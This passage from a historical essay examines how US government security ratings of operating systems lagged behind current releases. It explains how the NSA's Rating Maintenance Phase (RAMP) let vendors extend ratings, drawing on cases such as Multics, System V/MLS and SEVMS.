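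The two-thirds figure applies only once the ratings have caught up. In the example, four newer releases are unrated on the day of listing. If the NCSC extends the rating one release at a time, it finishes those four in month 32, but a fifth came out in month 30, so the current release has no rating until month 34, ten months after the original listing. A vendor allowed to skip the intermediate releases might catch up sooner. With M at eight months and a single team, the ratings never catch up, because every two years the vendor ships four releases and the team rates three, so the lag grows by one release.

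All this assumes evenly spaced releases, the same M for each, and a vendor that ships without waiting for the rating. A vendor could keep version lag at zero by holding each release until it was rated, but customers would then wait longer for new features and fixes.

Real products also had parts that were released on separate schedules. The rated configuration of IBM's mainframe system MVS/ESA consisted of eight programs, each with its own version number. If each program had a new release once a year, on scattered dates, some part of the configuration would change every six or seven weeks.

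Hammer (1989), in *Rating Maintenance Phase Program*, gives a rough idea of the real value of r. He wrote that vendors often marketed new releases every few months and kept several versions under development at all times. On a fast cycle, developers started on the next release before they had frozen the code of the current one. Hammer was explaining why the NCSC needed a way to extend ratings, so he had reason to stress the fast cases, and he gives no figures for particular products. Systems at B2 and above may well have changed more slowly, but in 1989 their ratings could not be extended, and each new version needed its own evaluation. For them M was the length of that evaluation. If it took a year from shipping, a vendor with yearly releases would never have had a rating on its current release.

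### When the evaluation started

T differs from evaluation duration because an evaluation could begin well before a release shipped or long after. The start date affected the lag as much as the length of the evaluation did.

In *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*, the National Computer Security Center recommended holding the readiness review for C2 and B1 products about eight months before release. If the evaluation took about a year, the rating would come about four months after the product shipped. A vendor releasing every six months would have the rating before its next release, but for a vendor releasing every three months, the rated version would be one release behind.

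AT&T planned a shorter lag for its B2 candidate, UNIX System V Release 4.1 Enhanced Security. Formal evaluation was to take 21 months, but according to the bulletin in the National Security Agency's catalogue, the rating and the product were both due in December 1992, so T would have been roughly zero. This was only a plan, made in March 1991, and a delay in the evaluation alone would have increased T.

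A late start to evaluation added to the XTS-200's lag. Honeywell Federal Systems released version 3.1 of its operating system, STOP, in September 1989, and formal evaluation began ten months later. If the NCSC had kept to its schedule, it would have issued the rating about two years after release. On 5 December 1991 the evaluation was still unfinished, and version 3.1 was at least 26 months old. If Honeywell released a new version every six months, version 3.1 was four releases behind by then, but the bulletin does not give the actual release schedule. It also does not specify which version the NCSC would rate, so the team may have moved to a later one.

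AT&T's planned evaluation was the longer of the two, yet it would have produced the fresher rating.

### Were rated releases obsolete on listing?

These numbers make it plausible that rated releases were often obsolete by the time they reached the EPL, but this is hard to confirm release by release. The NSA published the listing date of every rated system but almost never the date the vendor first shipped that release. The table shows what is known for five B-class systems.

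| Rated release | Class | Listing date | State on listing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multics MR11.0 | B2 | 1 September 1985 | Probably no more than 14 months old | Discontinued by June 1986 |
| System V/MLS 1.1.2 | B1 | 7 September 1989 | Shipping date unknown | Replaced by 1.2.0, also rated B1 |
| MVS/ESA | B1 | 17 September 1990 | Shipping dates unknown | No rating possible for later changes |
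| Trusted XENIX 2.0 | B2 | 22 January 1991 | Dropped by IBM, sold by Trusted Information Systems | Version for other makers' PCs under evaluation in December 1991 |
| CMW+ 1.0 | B1 | 30 January 1991 | Limited to A/UX 1.1 and two Macintosh models | Unknown |

None of the five has a documented successor that was on sale on the day of listing. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because shipping dates are missing for four of the five.

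Multics is the exception to the claim. Its evaluation took 33 months, but the release that earned the rating did not exist when the evaluation began. Van Vleck reports that Honeywell used release MR11.0 to correct all the non-trivial flaws found in the penetration tests of February to July 1984, so that release probably shipped after the tests, at most 14 months before the rating. Sibert recalls that the product was supposed to be frozen partway through the evaluation but kept changing as the evaluators found more problems. He says the same of nearly every other evaluation. These changes made evaluations longer, but they also made the rated release newer than the evaluation's starting date would suggest.

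MR11.0 had the known critical fixes, which Honeywell had issued before the rating. Gary Dixon, who later reviewed security changes to Multics, doesn't recall any significant problems in the releases that followed.

The rating covered two families of Honeywell mainframe, the Level 68 and the DPS-8M. Van Vleck's timeline lists the Level 68 under 1978–1982 and the DPS-8M under 1982–1987, so the Level 68 already belonged to the previous generation when the rating was issued.

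Accounts differ on when Honeywell cancelled Multics development, and none clearly puts the cancellation before the rating. Van Vleck's chronology dates both the cancellation and the closing of the main development laboratory, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to June 1986. The *Multics timeline 1965-2014*, on the website of the system's former developers, the Multicians, gives 1985 without a month, so the cancellation could have come before September. Sibert remembers that Honeywell waited until the evaluation had just finished, although he also dates the B2 certificate to July 1985. Honeywell may have decided to cancel in 1985 and closed the laboratory the following year.

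Some work on the software continued after the laboratory closed. For about two years, Dixon's team in Phoenix specially reviewed changes to the security software before they could go into a release. Multics was probably current when it reached the EPL, and within a year it had been discontinued but was still maintained.

The other four systems fit different senses of "obsolete". CMW+ was rated only on the Macintosh IIx and IIcx with release 1.1 of A/UX, so the rating would not cover any customer who needed a newer Macintosh or a newer A/UX, even if SecureWare had not changed CMW+ itself.

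Trusted XENIX's new owner was still developing it, but the rating covered only IBM's own PC AT and several PS/2 models. Nearly a year later, a version for 286 and 386 clones was still in design analysis, so buyers with clones had no rated configuration.

MVS/ESA is the clearest case of a rating that could not be extended to later releases. IBM chose not to take part in rating maintenance, and the National Security Agency noted in the EPL entry that the NCSC was therefore "unable to evaluate future changes to the system". The rating also depended on a specified list of IBM's program fixes. After September 1990, the version lag could only grow unless IBM began a new evaluation.

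Ratings kept up better with new versions of System V/MLS. By December 1991 the NSA also listed version 1.2.0 at B1, with a 1990 report number, which suggests that it was rated about a year after the older version. The underlying UNIX had moved further ahead. The version of System V/MLS rated in 1989 ran with UNIX System V Release 3.1.1, and by March 1991 AT&T was marketing Release 4.0. Unisys also obtained a rating for a later release of its OS 1100 mainframe system. The NCSC rated the first security release B1 in September 1989, and the NSA's December 1991 list includes the later one at the same class.

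Repeat evaluations like these were common. Smith finds that, in the American, British and Australian lists, an average of 38 per cent of the evaluations completed each year since 1987 were repeats. Some were for a second country's criteria, but the earliest reason for a repeat was a new version of a product that already had a rating. Digital's SEVMS got a new rating roughly once a year in the mid-1990s. Repeat evaluations could stop a vendor's lag from growing indefinitely, but each one that needed a full evaluation also took up evaluators' time.

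Windows NT would be a useful comparison outside the B classes because its releases are well known. Smith reports only that "Version 3" received a C2 rating in 1995 and a European rating, E3, in 1996, which is not specific enough to calculate how many releases behind the ratings were. If both ratings covered the same release, buyers who needed the European rating waited about a year longer.

### How ratings aged on the list

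There is better evidence that products became obsolete after listing. As Hammer notes, products could stay on the EPL without any rating maintenance. The NSA kept old ratings listed for years. Its January 1992 catalogue still had the 1985 entry for Multics, more than five years after Multics was cancelled. It also had the December 1984 A1 entry for Honeywell's SCOMP running STOP 2.1, although Honeywell had been selling STOP 3.1 on the newer XTS-200 since September 1989.

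According to Van Vleck, no other operating system had reached B2 or higher by 1990. So from mid-1986, at the latest, until the rating of Trusted XENIX, the only operating system listed at B2 was one that its vendor had cancelled. Buyers who wanted a rating of at least B2 and a product that its vendor had not cancelled had only SCOMP, rated A1. The cause was a shortage of rated products more than the delay to any one of them, but the effect on buyers was much the same.

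### The buyer's choice

In late 1991, customers of Honeywell Federal Systems faced an especially stark choice between an old rated release and a new unrated one. SCOMP had the highest rating the NCSC gave, but it was a modified 16-bit minicomputer with a basic terminal interface. The XTS-200 could have up to four processors, provided two gigabytes of virtual memory and supported much of the UNIX System V interface, so it could run far more software. It had no rating yet, and Honeywell was seeking only B3, one class below SCOMP's rating.

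The rated release came with a published analysis that a certifier could use, while for the new one the buyer had only a related design and the vendor's intentions. The National Computer Security Center warned that a product being in evaluation "does not necessarily imply any security features or assurances". It told buyers to plan for the possibility that the evaluated configuration would differ significantly from the one they had bought, or that the evaluation would never finish. A buyer could protect itself with a contract obliging the vendor to supply the rated release when it arrived, but this would help only if a release was eventually rated. The center also advised buyers to check the version, configuration and rating themselves whenever a vendor claimed to have an evaluated product.

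Some vendors sold the rated release as a separate item. Customers who wanted the exact version of IBM's VM system that the NCSC had rated C2 in 1989 had to order the "C2 Security (US Dept. of Defense) Features". Prime Computer gave the C2 release of its Primos operating system a separate product number. This kept the rated release available after the standard product had been updated, but left the vendor with an extra version to support. Hammer's list of the benefits of rating maintenance includes being able to drop support for outdated rated products and to offer the latest ones in procurements that favoured or required a rating. Presumably some vendors had been supporting old releases, and bidding with them, because those releases had ratings.

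A buyer also could not assume that products rated at the same class in 1985 and 1991 had met the same standard. Boebert, the Honeywell manager, describes "criteria creep", in which evaluators interpreted the requirements more strictly as they came to see the threat as greater. A vendor that arrived two years later therefore spent more to reach the same class. The NCSC could freeze its interpretations and accept systems that were already dated, or tighten them and leave earlier ratings based on easier ones. Boebert says the process never solved this problem.

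Buyers had an easier choice at C2 than at B2 and above, where there were very few current product lines. A 1987 policy required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, and most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at that class. Lipner writes that a government customer would have found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not been through a C2 evaluation. The release delivered was not necessarily the one on the EPL, but the buyer could choose among several current product lines.

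### Isolated and seldom-changed systems

Arguably, though, version lag mattered little at the sites that ran multilevel systems. Multics was designed for a closed machine room, with trained and trusted operators and hardware from a trusted manufacturer. At the Air Force Data Services Center, everyone who used the machines that processed classified information had a clearance. Only someone already logged in could exploit the flaws the evaluators found, and the evaluation left out the TCP/IP network software. A site like that had little need for new features, and by not upgrading it kept the configuration the evaluators had examined. In those conditions, it may have been reasonable to stay a few releases behind in exchange for the rating.

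The objection holds for replaced releases but is much weaker for missing fixes. A locked room keeps strangers out, but the Air Force center's Secret-cleared programmers were meant to log in, and a logged-in programmer could have exploited those flaws. The five critical ones let a user take over the whole system. While the evaluators were testing, live machines at the center were running the same release and processing Top Secret information. Sibert recalls that even critical fixes took a while to reach the systems the team used for its tests.

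Some rated systems were open to outside users. The NCSC kept Dockmaster, its unclassified Multics machine with many outside users, running until 1998, about twelve years after Multics was cancelled. By the mid-1990s the center was calling it "a very old platform" and trying to replace it. Multics lacked many of the network features the evaluation programme wanted, so the programme had to put its web server on a different machine.

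## How the Rating Maintenance Phase worked

Vendors released new versions so often that evaluating each one from the beginning was "both impractical and impossible" (Bergendahl, Bottomly et al., *Rating Maintenance Phase Program Document*, 1995). Under the Rating Maintenance Phase (RAMP), the vendor's own staff instead analysed every change since the last rated release, and the NSA reviewed their work and decided whether to extend the rating. RAMP was meant to keep the EPL filled with products that were still on sale.

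The NCSC introduced RAMP in 1987 and published its first programme document, by Hammer, in June 1989. Its rules covered ratings only up to B1 and applied mainly to operating systems. The NSA announced new rules for C2 and B1 on 19 December 1991, and for B2, B3 and A1 on 30 September 1992. The 1995 document combined the two sets. It also covered databases and network products, but left out C1, which the NSA no longer evaluated. One of its five authors was Olin Sibert, who had been on the Multics evaluation team, and vendors helped with the rewriting.

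Hammer's document required participation for every product under evaluation at C1, C2 or B1, and by 1998 the National Computer Security Center listed refusal to participate as a reason to end an evaluation. IBM's MVS/ESA still earned its B1 rating in September 1990 without participating, though its evaluation may have begun before the requirement took effect.

### Preparing during the original evaluation

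RAMP always built on a full evaluation, and the vendor had to prepare for it during that evaluation. The main document was the Rating Maintenance Plan, in which the vendor explained how it would control and analyse changes. The plan listed the people responsible and every item under control, such as source code, manuals, design documents and tests. It also covered emergency fixes. The vendor had to argue convincingly in the plan that its procedures could handle any kind of change. The evaluation team assessed the plan along with the product, and the vendor needed approval before formal evaluation could begin.

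Some vendors would start developing the next release before the evaluated version received its rating, so Hammer required the plan to be in force before that work began. Otherwise the vendor would have no complete record of the differences between the two versions, and the NCSC could not connect the new release to the one it had examined.

The Vendor Security Analyst (VSA), a vendor employee trained by the NSA, was responsible for the technical work. Large products could have several VSAs. Bergendahl and colleagues describe the analyst as in effect the NSA's representative inside the company, with authority to approve changes. A responsible corporate officer, who could commit money and staff and refuse changes to the TCB, was accountable for the whole effort. Hammer advised vendors against choosing very junior analysts, who might lack influence, or very senior ones, who might lack time.

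By 1995 the training consisted of 80 to 100 hours of private study, an examination and a five-day class near Baltimore. The class practised on Trusted MINIX, a version of a small operating system, and trainees were to imagine that it had already earned a C2 rating. Each trainee picked a requested change, analysed its effect on security, wrote the engineering order for it and defended the result before a mock review board. Hammer had conceded that the earlier course could not prepare someone to work unsupervised as an evaluator, but he thought it was enough for someone starting from a system that evaluators had already examined.

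The NSA assigned one of its evaluators, usually from the original team, as the product's technical point of contact. This person advised the vendor and had to represent the vendor's view in discussions among evaluators, some of which involved other companies' confidential information. The two duties could conflict. Bergendahl and colleagues write that the contact may argue the vendor's case on Dockmaster and then post a personal reply opposing it.

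### One cycle, from one listing to the next

A cycle ran from one EPL entry to the next. As developers proposed changes, the analysts assessed how each affected security. A change affected the TCB if it altered the TCB's code or documentation, moved its boundary, added to it, or indirectly influenced how any part of it worked. A change was security-relevant if it directly affected the upkeep of security data or a mechanism that enforced the security policy, such as access control. A faster way to sort directory entries, for example, might affect the TCB without being security-relevant.

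The analysts reviewed the design of each approved change, checked that the tests still covered the product, and made sure the manuals and design documents matched the new code. They also had to consider changes together, because one change might rely on a condition that another had removed. For every change, the vendor recorded a description, the issues and conclusions of the analysis, the items affected, and the status of the work. The vendor could keep this record in the change-tracking database its developers already used.

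Every quarter, the analyst and the NSA's contact each posted a status report on Dockmaster. The NSA could remove a product from RAMP if its vendor missed two reports in a row.

At least once a cycle, the analyst audited a sample of the records, and so did the NSA's contact, though they could do this together. They checked that developers had made only approved changes and that the security analysis was sound. As a rule of thumb, Bergendahl and colleagues suggest auditing about 10 per cent of the records and dividing the effort as follows:

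- 70 per cent on major security-relevant changes, such as new features
- 20 per cent on minor security-relevant changes, such as fixes to security bugs
- 10 per cent on changes with no security relevance

Suppose a release contains 30 major changes, 70 minor ones and 200 with no security relevance, and each record takes equally long to audit. The auditor would check 30 records: 21 major, six minor and three from the remaining 200. Most of the effort would go to the changes where a mistake would matter most, but an important change that the analyst had wrongly classed as irrelevant would have only a 1.5 per cent chance of being checked. The rules partly made up for this by requiring the NSA's contact to read the descriptions of all changes, including those too unimportant to appear in the vendor's report.

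Before submitting a release, the vendor normally reran the entire security test suite on a representative sample of hardware. It could run only part of the suite if it showed the review board that the changes could not have affected the rest.

The vendor then summarized the cycle in a Rating Maintenance Report. Major security-relevant changes needed a full description, with the analysis, test results and pointers to the code. Other changes needed only a title of a line or two and a reference number. The report also had to explain how the product still met the requirements of its class and disclose any breakdown in the vendor's procedures. The corporate officer signed the covering letter. The vendor sent the report with a draft of the new EPL entry and an updated version of the original Final Evaluation Report, with changes marked by bars in the margin.

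The Technical Review Board (TRB) worked to a fixed timetable:

1. Four weeks before the meeting, the vendor sent its documents to the NSA's contact, who had a week to distribute them.
2. Board members took two weeks to read them and post comments.
3. The analysts used the last week to prepare answers, then presented the changes to the board in person.
4. The board had up to a week after the meeting to make its recommendation.
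5. The programme's managers had up to another week to accept the release, accept it on conditions, or reject it.

If they accepted it, the new release went on the EPL and the next cycle began.

The review took up to six weeks. A vendor could submit its report as soon as it had stopped changing the release, and Hammer thought an efficient vendor could get its listing at about the time the product shipped. On the 1995 timetable, that meant finishing the changes and the paperwork about six weeks before shipping. The board met in the middle of the month, so a vendor that missed a session presumably waited about a month for the next one.

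An unfinished report could also cause delay, because the board would not consider a release until the Final Evaluation Report on the previous rated version was complete. The report on Multics came out nine months after the system's rating. Under the 1995 rules, the next release would have had to wait for it.

### The burden of proof

Under RAMP, the vendor rather than the NSA's team had to convince the board that each new release met the requirements of its class. Bergendahl and colleagues expected the vendor's analysts to work at the same level of detail as the original evaluators. Any effort saved came from analysing only the changes and reusing the rest of the evidence.

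They justify this by arguing that the hardest part of an evaluation is agreeing on what the requirements mean for a particular product. Once the NSA and the vendor have agreed, maintaining that understanding is said to be generally straightforward, "even in the face of significant changes". This fits the earlier disputes over wording, but it applies best to changes in parts of the product that the two sides have already discussed. If a vendor adds a new kind of object to the system, the two sides may have to start arguing again.

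The arrangement also made the vendor a judge of its own product, so RAMP depended on the honesty and competence of the vendor's analysts. They were typically developers, and their employer wanted the rating. At C2 and B1, the NSA only advised, reviewed and audited. A board with as few as four members and two weeks to read the papers could question the analysts closely, but it could hardly repeat their study of the code.

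Under Hammer's rules, if a vendor knowingly misrepresented the product or its procedures, the NCSC would permanently end RAMP for that product and stop recognising the analysts responsible. It would also withdraw the rating of that release and of any later release that depended on it, and investigate earlier releases. The originally evaluated version would keep its rating regardless, so a vendor risked only what it had gained through RAMP. A release could also lose its rating, at least temporarily, through an honest mistake such as losing records, because this broke the chain of evidence back to the evaluation.

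### From the 1989 rules to those of 1995

By 1989 the NCSC had specified much more of how a vendor should organise its work. Hammer describes two boards at the vendor, each of which included an analyst. A Configuration Control Board approved every change before developers made it, though the corporate officer could veto the board's decisions. A Configuration Review Board then checked that the developers had made the approved change correctly and altered nothing else. Vendors could use existing committees for this or propose something equally effective. Security had to take absolute priority over performance, cost and marketability.

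The 1995 requirements do not include either board. They focus on the results the NSA needed to see, such as a record for each change, and let vendors fit the analysis into their existing development process.

The NSA also asked C2 and B1 vendors for less advance planning. In 1989, every maintenance report had to forecast the major changes expected over the next two release cycles or 18 months, whichever was longer. The NCSC used these forecasts to try to give vendors at least one cycle's warning that a product would need a new evaluation. Bergendahl and colleagues dropped the requirement for C2 and B1 products because it demanded more planning and commitment than was appropriate in commercial development. This gave vendors more flexibility but made them more likely to find out late that a release had changed too much for RAMP.

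Hammer's reviewers could arrive with only a few days' notice and trace a recent change through all its records, but by 1995 vendors could expect at least ten working days to prepare for an unscheduled audit.

### Extra checks from B2 upwards

The NSA kept a larger role in the higher classes, whose products protected more sensitive information. The table shows the main differences under the 1995 rules.

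| Part of the cycle | C2 and B1 | B2, B3 and A1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | NSA review only in special cases | Future Change Review Board at the start of every cycle |
| Security analysis | Vendor's analysts | Security Analysis Team, with NSA evaluators if needed |
| What the analysis examines | Design of each change | Design and implementation |
| Penetration testing | Not required | Required for most changes |
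| Extra results in the report | None | Covert channels, system architecture and penetration tests; at A1, also the match between specification and code |

The Future Change Review Board, drawn from senior evaluators and programme managers, heard the analyst describe the planned changes and their likely effects on security. It then recommended who should do the analysis and estimated how much work it would take. For simple changes, the vendor's analysts might be enough, and they might not have to appear before the TRB in person. For complex ones, the board could recommend adding several NSA evaluators. The vendor submitted its summary three weeks before the meeting, and the final decision could come as late as two weeks afterwards, so the process could add five weeks to the start of a cycle.

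Some of the work also needed people from outside the company. For instance, the developers who had written a system's code would find it hard to judge objectively whether it was still modular. Penetration testing was adversarial, and in the original evaluation the NSA's team had done it without relying on the vendor. Bergendahl and colleagues thought some very simple changes could go without new penetration tests, but they expected most to need them, to help rule out side effects.

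A vendor might have to reopen the covert channel analysis just because the same software was moved to a faster machine. The rate of a covert channel depends on how quickly one program can set a signal and another can read it. If this takes T seconds and carries one bit, the channel leaks 1/T bits per second. When T is 1.25 seconds, the rate is 0.8 bits per second. A machine twice as fast halves T and doubles the rate to 1.6 bits per second.

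This matters because the Orange Book treated channels slower than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings and asked that systems be able to audit the use of faster ones wherever possible. The same software could therefore have a channel below that limit on one model and above it on the next. A faster processor would make less difference if the exchange spent most of its time waiting for a disk, so someone had to measure the channel again on the new machine.

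Bergendahl and colleagues say that faster hardware was a very common reason for using RAMP. Moving from one processor to several was even harder, because programs running at the same time could interfere with each other in new ways. They cite this as a change that would probably need a covert channel specialist. *Covert Channels* cites a 1996 report for the Naval Research Laboratory that concluded that the trend towards faster multiprocessors with shared memory made fast covert channels much more likely.

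### A release at B1 and at B2

Suppose a vendor plans a release with two changes. The old login program allows five wrong passwords but resets its count when the caller disconnects, so an attacker can hang up and keep guessing. The first change keeps the count in memory between calls. The second adds named shared memory segments, which let two running programs read and write the same data.

At B1, the vendor's analyst handles both changes. The login fix is security-relevant but probably minor. The analyst records what was wrong, checks the new code's design, and adds a test that disconnects after four wrong guesses and calls again. The fix takes up a line or two in the maintenance report.

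The shared segments need far more analysis. Each one is a storage object, so it must carry a label, and the system must apply the mandatory rules whenever a program tries to use it. The owner needs a way to decide who else may use the segment, and the audit record must cover its creation, use and deletion. The system must also clear the memory before giving it to someone else. The analyst must make sure that developers update the policy model, manuals, design documents and tests. If nobody has settled how a requirement applies to such an object, the NSA may have to issue an interpretation.

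Then the analyst considers the two changes together. The login fix assumes that no ordinary program can reach the memory that holds the count. If the new feature lets a program open that memory as a shared segment, an attacker can reset the count and keep guessing. Each change might be acceptable alone, but together they would leave the bug unfixed. Once the vendor has closed this gap and rerun the tests, the analyst defends the release before the TRB.

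At B2, the analyst would first describe both changes to the Future Change Review Board. The board might leave the login fix to the vendor and assign NSA evaluators to the shared segments. The vendor would have to add the segments to its formal model and top-level specification. The evaluators would study how the new code fitted into the TCB's structure and try to break in, probably starting with the interaction between the segments and the login count.

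The evaluators would also look for covert channels, and they could find one in the segment names. A Top Secret program creates a segment called X to signal a 1, or leaves the name unused to signal a 0. A Secret program then tries to create a segment with the same name. If the system reports that the name is taken, the Secret program has received a 1, even though it can't open the segment. At 20 attempts per second, the pair could pass up to 20 bits per second. The vendor could close this channel by giving each label its own set of names, so that a Secret program can't detect which names Top Secret programs have used.

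The B1 requirements do not include a covert channel analysis, so the same release could keep a B1 rating with the channel open if it met the other requirements. At B2, the vendor would have to address the channel.

### How much change was too much

The NSA never set a numerical limit on how much a product could change under RAMP. In 1989 Hammer could describe only the extremes: changes that didn't affect the TCB were always eligible, and most architectural changes were ineligible. Small changes could also add up over several cycles until the NCSC considered the result a new product. In 1995 Bergendahl and colleagues wrote that nobody had established an objective measure of "too much" change, which would vary with the system and its class.

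The number of altered lines would have been a poor measure of a change's effect on security. A large change to a printing program outside the TCB might have no effect, while a short change to the code that compares labels could undermine the whole policy. Leaving the decision to experienced reviewers made sense technically, but it was hard on vendors, because the NSA could stop a cycle at any time and require a new evaluation. B2 vendors at least had the early review, whereas C2 and B1 vendors could ask the TRB about their plans when they presented a finished release.

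RAMP could normally extend a product's rating but not raise or lower it. The 1995 rules allowed exceptions where the change was easy to assess. For example, a vendor that had stopped maintaining the formal specifications of an A1 product might use RAMP to move it down to B3.

Only the vendor that had earned a rating could maintain it through RAMP. If that vendor sold the product to another company, the new owner had to submit a proposal and go through a full evaluation, even if the code was identical. Bergendahl and colleagues reason that RAMP relied on the vendor's experience of being evaluated, and that the NSA had no other way to judge whether a new owner understood the product. Trusted XENIX passed from IBM to Trusted Information Systems before it received its B2 rating. If it had changed hands afterwards, the new owner would have had to go through a full evaluation under these rules.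 By November 1998 the National Computer Security Center was more flexible and told new owners to negotiate with the NSA.

### New interpretations and urgent fixes

Official interpretations of the Orange Book kept appearing after a product had earned its rating. According to NSA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the programme maintained a copy of the criteria annotated with all the current ones. If each interpretation had applied immediately, vendors might have had to redesign releases that were almost finished. Under the 1995 rules, one applied to a new release only if it concerned something the product contained and met at least one of two conditions:

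- The NSA had approved it before the product's most recent EPL entry.
- The NSA had approved it more than a year before the vendor submitted its maintenance report.

If a product were listed in January 1995 and an interpretation were approved that March, a release submitted in June would not have to comply with the interpretation. If the NSA listed that release in July, the next release would have to comply, because the interpretation would then be older than the latest entry. If the vendor instead submitted nothing until June 1996, that release would have to comply, because more than a year would have passed. The 1989 recommendations were similar, but also let the NCSC set an earlier date for an urgent interpretation.

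The grace period did not cover new features, which had to meet the requirements from the start, or flaws revealed by penetration testing, which the vendor had to correct. If someone discovered that the original evaluators had misread a requirement, the vendor had to make the product comply, but could agree on a reasonable schedule with the programme's managers.

Urgent security fixes got the most leeway. Bergendahl and colleagues thought a release that only fixed a critical flaw should not be delayed just because the product did not yet meet a recent interpretation. The managers could allow the release and agree on a later date for full compliance.

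Hammer had set out what a vendor should do about an exploitable bug. The vendor should assign a repair team, tell the NCSC at once, limit what outsiders learned, and repair or replace every system in use. It should also report progress weekly and package the repair so that an attacker could not easily work out the bug from it.

A release that fixed a bug counted as a different product. In Hammer's example, a bug found after version 1.1 shipped leads to two new versions, 1.0a and 1.1a. The NCSC would not rate a new version until the vendor had fixed every known bug and flaw, but it normally left existing ratings in place as long as the vendor was making every reasonable effort to protect users. So for a time, version 1.1 could be on the EPL with a known bug while 1.1a, which fixed it, had no rating.

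## What rating maintenance achieved

In its January 1992 catalogue, the National Security Agency wrote that the rated version of a product was "almost never" the current one, and gave this as the reason for RAMP. It published no figures to support the claim. If RAMP worked, newer releases should have begun to join or replace older ones on the EPL.

By 5 December 1991, the NCSC had extended the ratings of two B-class products, AT&T's System V/MLS and Unisys's OS 1100, both at B1. It had also extended two ratings at C2.

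| Product | Class | First rated | Rating extended | Interval | Changes in the new release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System V/MLS 1.1.2, then 1.2.0 | B1 | 7 September 1989 | 28 September 1990 | Nearly 13 months | New security features |
| OS 1100 Security Release I, then SB3R6 | B1 | 27 September 1989 | 5 April 1991 | 18 months | Fixes, faster performance, features unrelated to security |
| VAX/VMS 4.3 | C2 | 30 July 1986 | 9 May 1988 | 21 months | Not stated; still listed as version 4.3 |
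| Wang SVS/OS CAP 1.0, then 1.01 | C2 | 28 September 1990 | 16 September 1991 | Just under 12 months | Maintenance release |

These intervals run from one EPL listing to the next. Without shipping dates for the new releases, they don't show how long customers ran those releases unrated.

Only two B-class products, System V/MLS and OS 1100, had their ratings extended under RAMP, but few were eligible. Seven B-class products were on the list, and three of them held B2 ratings, which RAMP did not yet cover. Of the four at B1, IBM had chosen to leave MVS/ESA outside the programme, and CMW+ had been listed for only ten months.

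AT&T's release changed the security features. System V/MLS worked with a graphics terminal that could show several windows, each with its own classification. In version 1.2.0, a user could declassify text by cutting it from one window and pasting it into another, after a confirmation step and with extra audit records. This was a deliberate exception to the mandatory rules, so a mistake in it could have been serious. Unisys made no changes to its security policy, features or mechanisms, yet its extension came five months later in the cycle than AT&T's. The vendors' release schedules probably affected the timing more than the difficulty of the security analysis did.

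Both new releases were rated on the same computer models as before, and System V/MLS still ran with UNIX System V Release 3.1.1, so neither extension brought the underlying machine up to date.

### Three versions of SEVMS

Digital's SEVMS has the best record of repeated ratings in the mid-1990s. Smith counts three versions rated from 1994 to 1996, so the average gap between ratings was under 18 months. The original evaluation seems to have taken at least two years.

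The three SEVMS ratings, a slow first one followed by two quicker ones, fit the pattern RAMP was meant to produce, but Smith does not record whether any of them was a RAMP extension. The later two might have been full evaluations that went faster because the evaluators already knew the product, and he notes that evaluating a revised version under the same criteria is usually cheaper. He also gives no version numbers or shipping dates, so the version lag of each SEVMS release is unknown.

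The evidence of timing is better for Digital's standard operating system, by then called OpenVMS. Digital's *OpenVMS VAX V6.1 Cover Letter* (April 1994) states that the company planned to use RAMP to extend version 6.0's C2 rating to version 6.1. Customers could already install version 6.1, but it had not yet been rated.

Some customers probably could not stay on 6.0 in the meantime. Digital listed support for several VAX 4000 models among the new features of 6.1 and described it as "reintegrated" from a variant of version 5.5-2, which suggests that 6.0 did not run on those machines. Their owners would have had to wait for the extension before they could run a rated version 6. SEVMS was a separate product with its own ratings, so its customers may have had a longer or shorter wait.

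### Why 38 per cent is not RAMP's share

Smith found that an average of 38 per cent of the evaluations completed each year since 1987 were repeats. This does not by itself show that RAMP was heavily used, because RAMP applied only to the American programme. His survey covers 242 evaluations on American, British and Australian lists, some of them performed in Canada, France and Germany, under three sets of criteria. Fewer than half of all evaluations took place in the United States from 1993 onwards, and fewer than a quarter from 1996.

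The evaluations repeated for a second country's criteria may not have involved a new version. The survey also includes firewalls and other products that are not operating systems.

The 38 per cent is an average of yearly shares, so multiplying it by the total number of evaluations would not give the number of repeats. If two of four evaluations were repeats in one year and nine of 30 in another, the yearly shares would be 50 and 30 per cent, which average 40 per cent. But only 11 of the 34 evaluations, or 32 per cent, would be repeats.

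Even a count limited to the United States can mix RAMP extensions with full evaluations. Lipner writes that three products had completed B1 evaluations by 1990, one of them twice, on consecutive versions. Only System V/MLS fits that description, and its second rating was the RAMP extension of September 1990, not a full evaluation. Lipner warns that repeats make the growth of B1 look more significant than it was. If all three SEVMS ratings were at B1, SEVMS accounts for three of the 14 B1 ratings he counts from 1994 to 1996.

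### Testing the case for RAMP

The numbers alone can't settle whether RAMP was a sound idea. It could keep ratings current only if five things were true:

1. The vendor can identify every change since the last rated release.
2. Someone can judge the effect of a change on security without examining the whole system again.
3. The vendor's own analysts will judge it soundly.
4. The analysis and review take less time than the vendor takes to ship the next release.
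5. Enough customers want rated products to repay the cost.

The EPL gives some support to the idea that vendors could track their changes. Unisys listed 13 components in the TCB of OS 1100, each at a specific release, and listed the same 13 for the new version. Wang could state that it had released nothing between its two rated versions. Both companies made their own hardware and software. SecureWare would have had a harder time with CMW+, which was built on Apple's A/UX, because it would have needed a full account of Apple's changes in the next release of A/UX.

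Some people valued the discipline for more than ratings. In *LSPP requirements*, a message to a Red Hat mailing list, Casey Schaufler (2006) defended the RAMP programme document, known as the Pink Book after its cover. He called it the best tutorial on software process anywhere, useful even to people deciding what to avoid. He presumably meant the 1989 edition, which set out the vendor's procedures in more detail than the later one. Schaufler recalls saving "a major OS from collapse" by threatening to impose the Pink Book's process unless the developers got organised. The system then came out on time every quarter for more than seven years.

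Schaufler's account is good evidence for controlling changes but weaker evidence for RAMP, because the threat of the process was enough and the developers apparently never had to follow it. Schaufler doesn't name the system or mention a rating, and a system with quarterly releases would have been among the hardest to keep rated.

A change is easiest to judge separately when the TCB is small and divided into independent modules. Until 1992, however, RAMP covered only the lower classes, where the TCB could include much of the operating system. It left out B2 systems, which were better suited to RAMP because the Orange Book required them to be modular.

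In its EPL entry for VSLAN, a B2-rated network product from Verdix, the NSA warned that joining two evaluated components could create covert channels or ways to break in that neither evaluation had revealed. It concluded that evaluators must always examine a network as a whole. Adding a new feature to old code can create the same problems inside one computer. At B1, RAMP did not require the penetration tests that might have exposed them. If the original evaluators had missed a flaw in code that then stayed the same, the vendor's analysts were also unlikely to find it.

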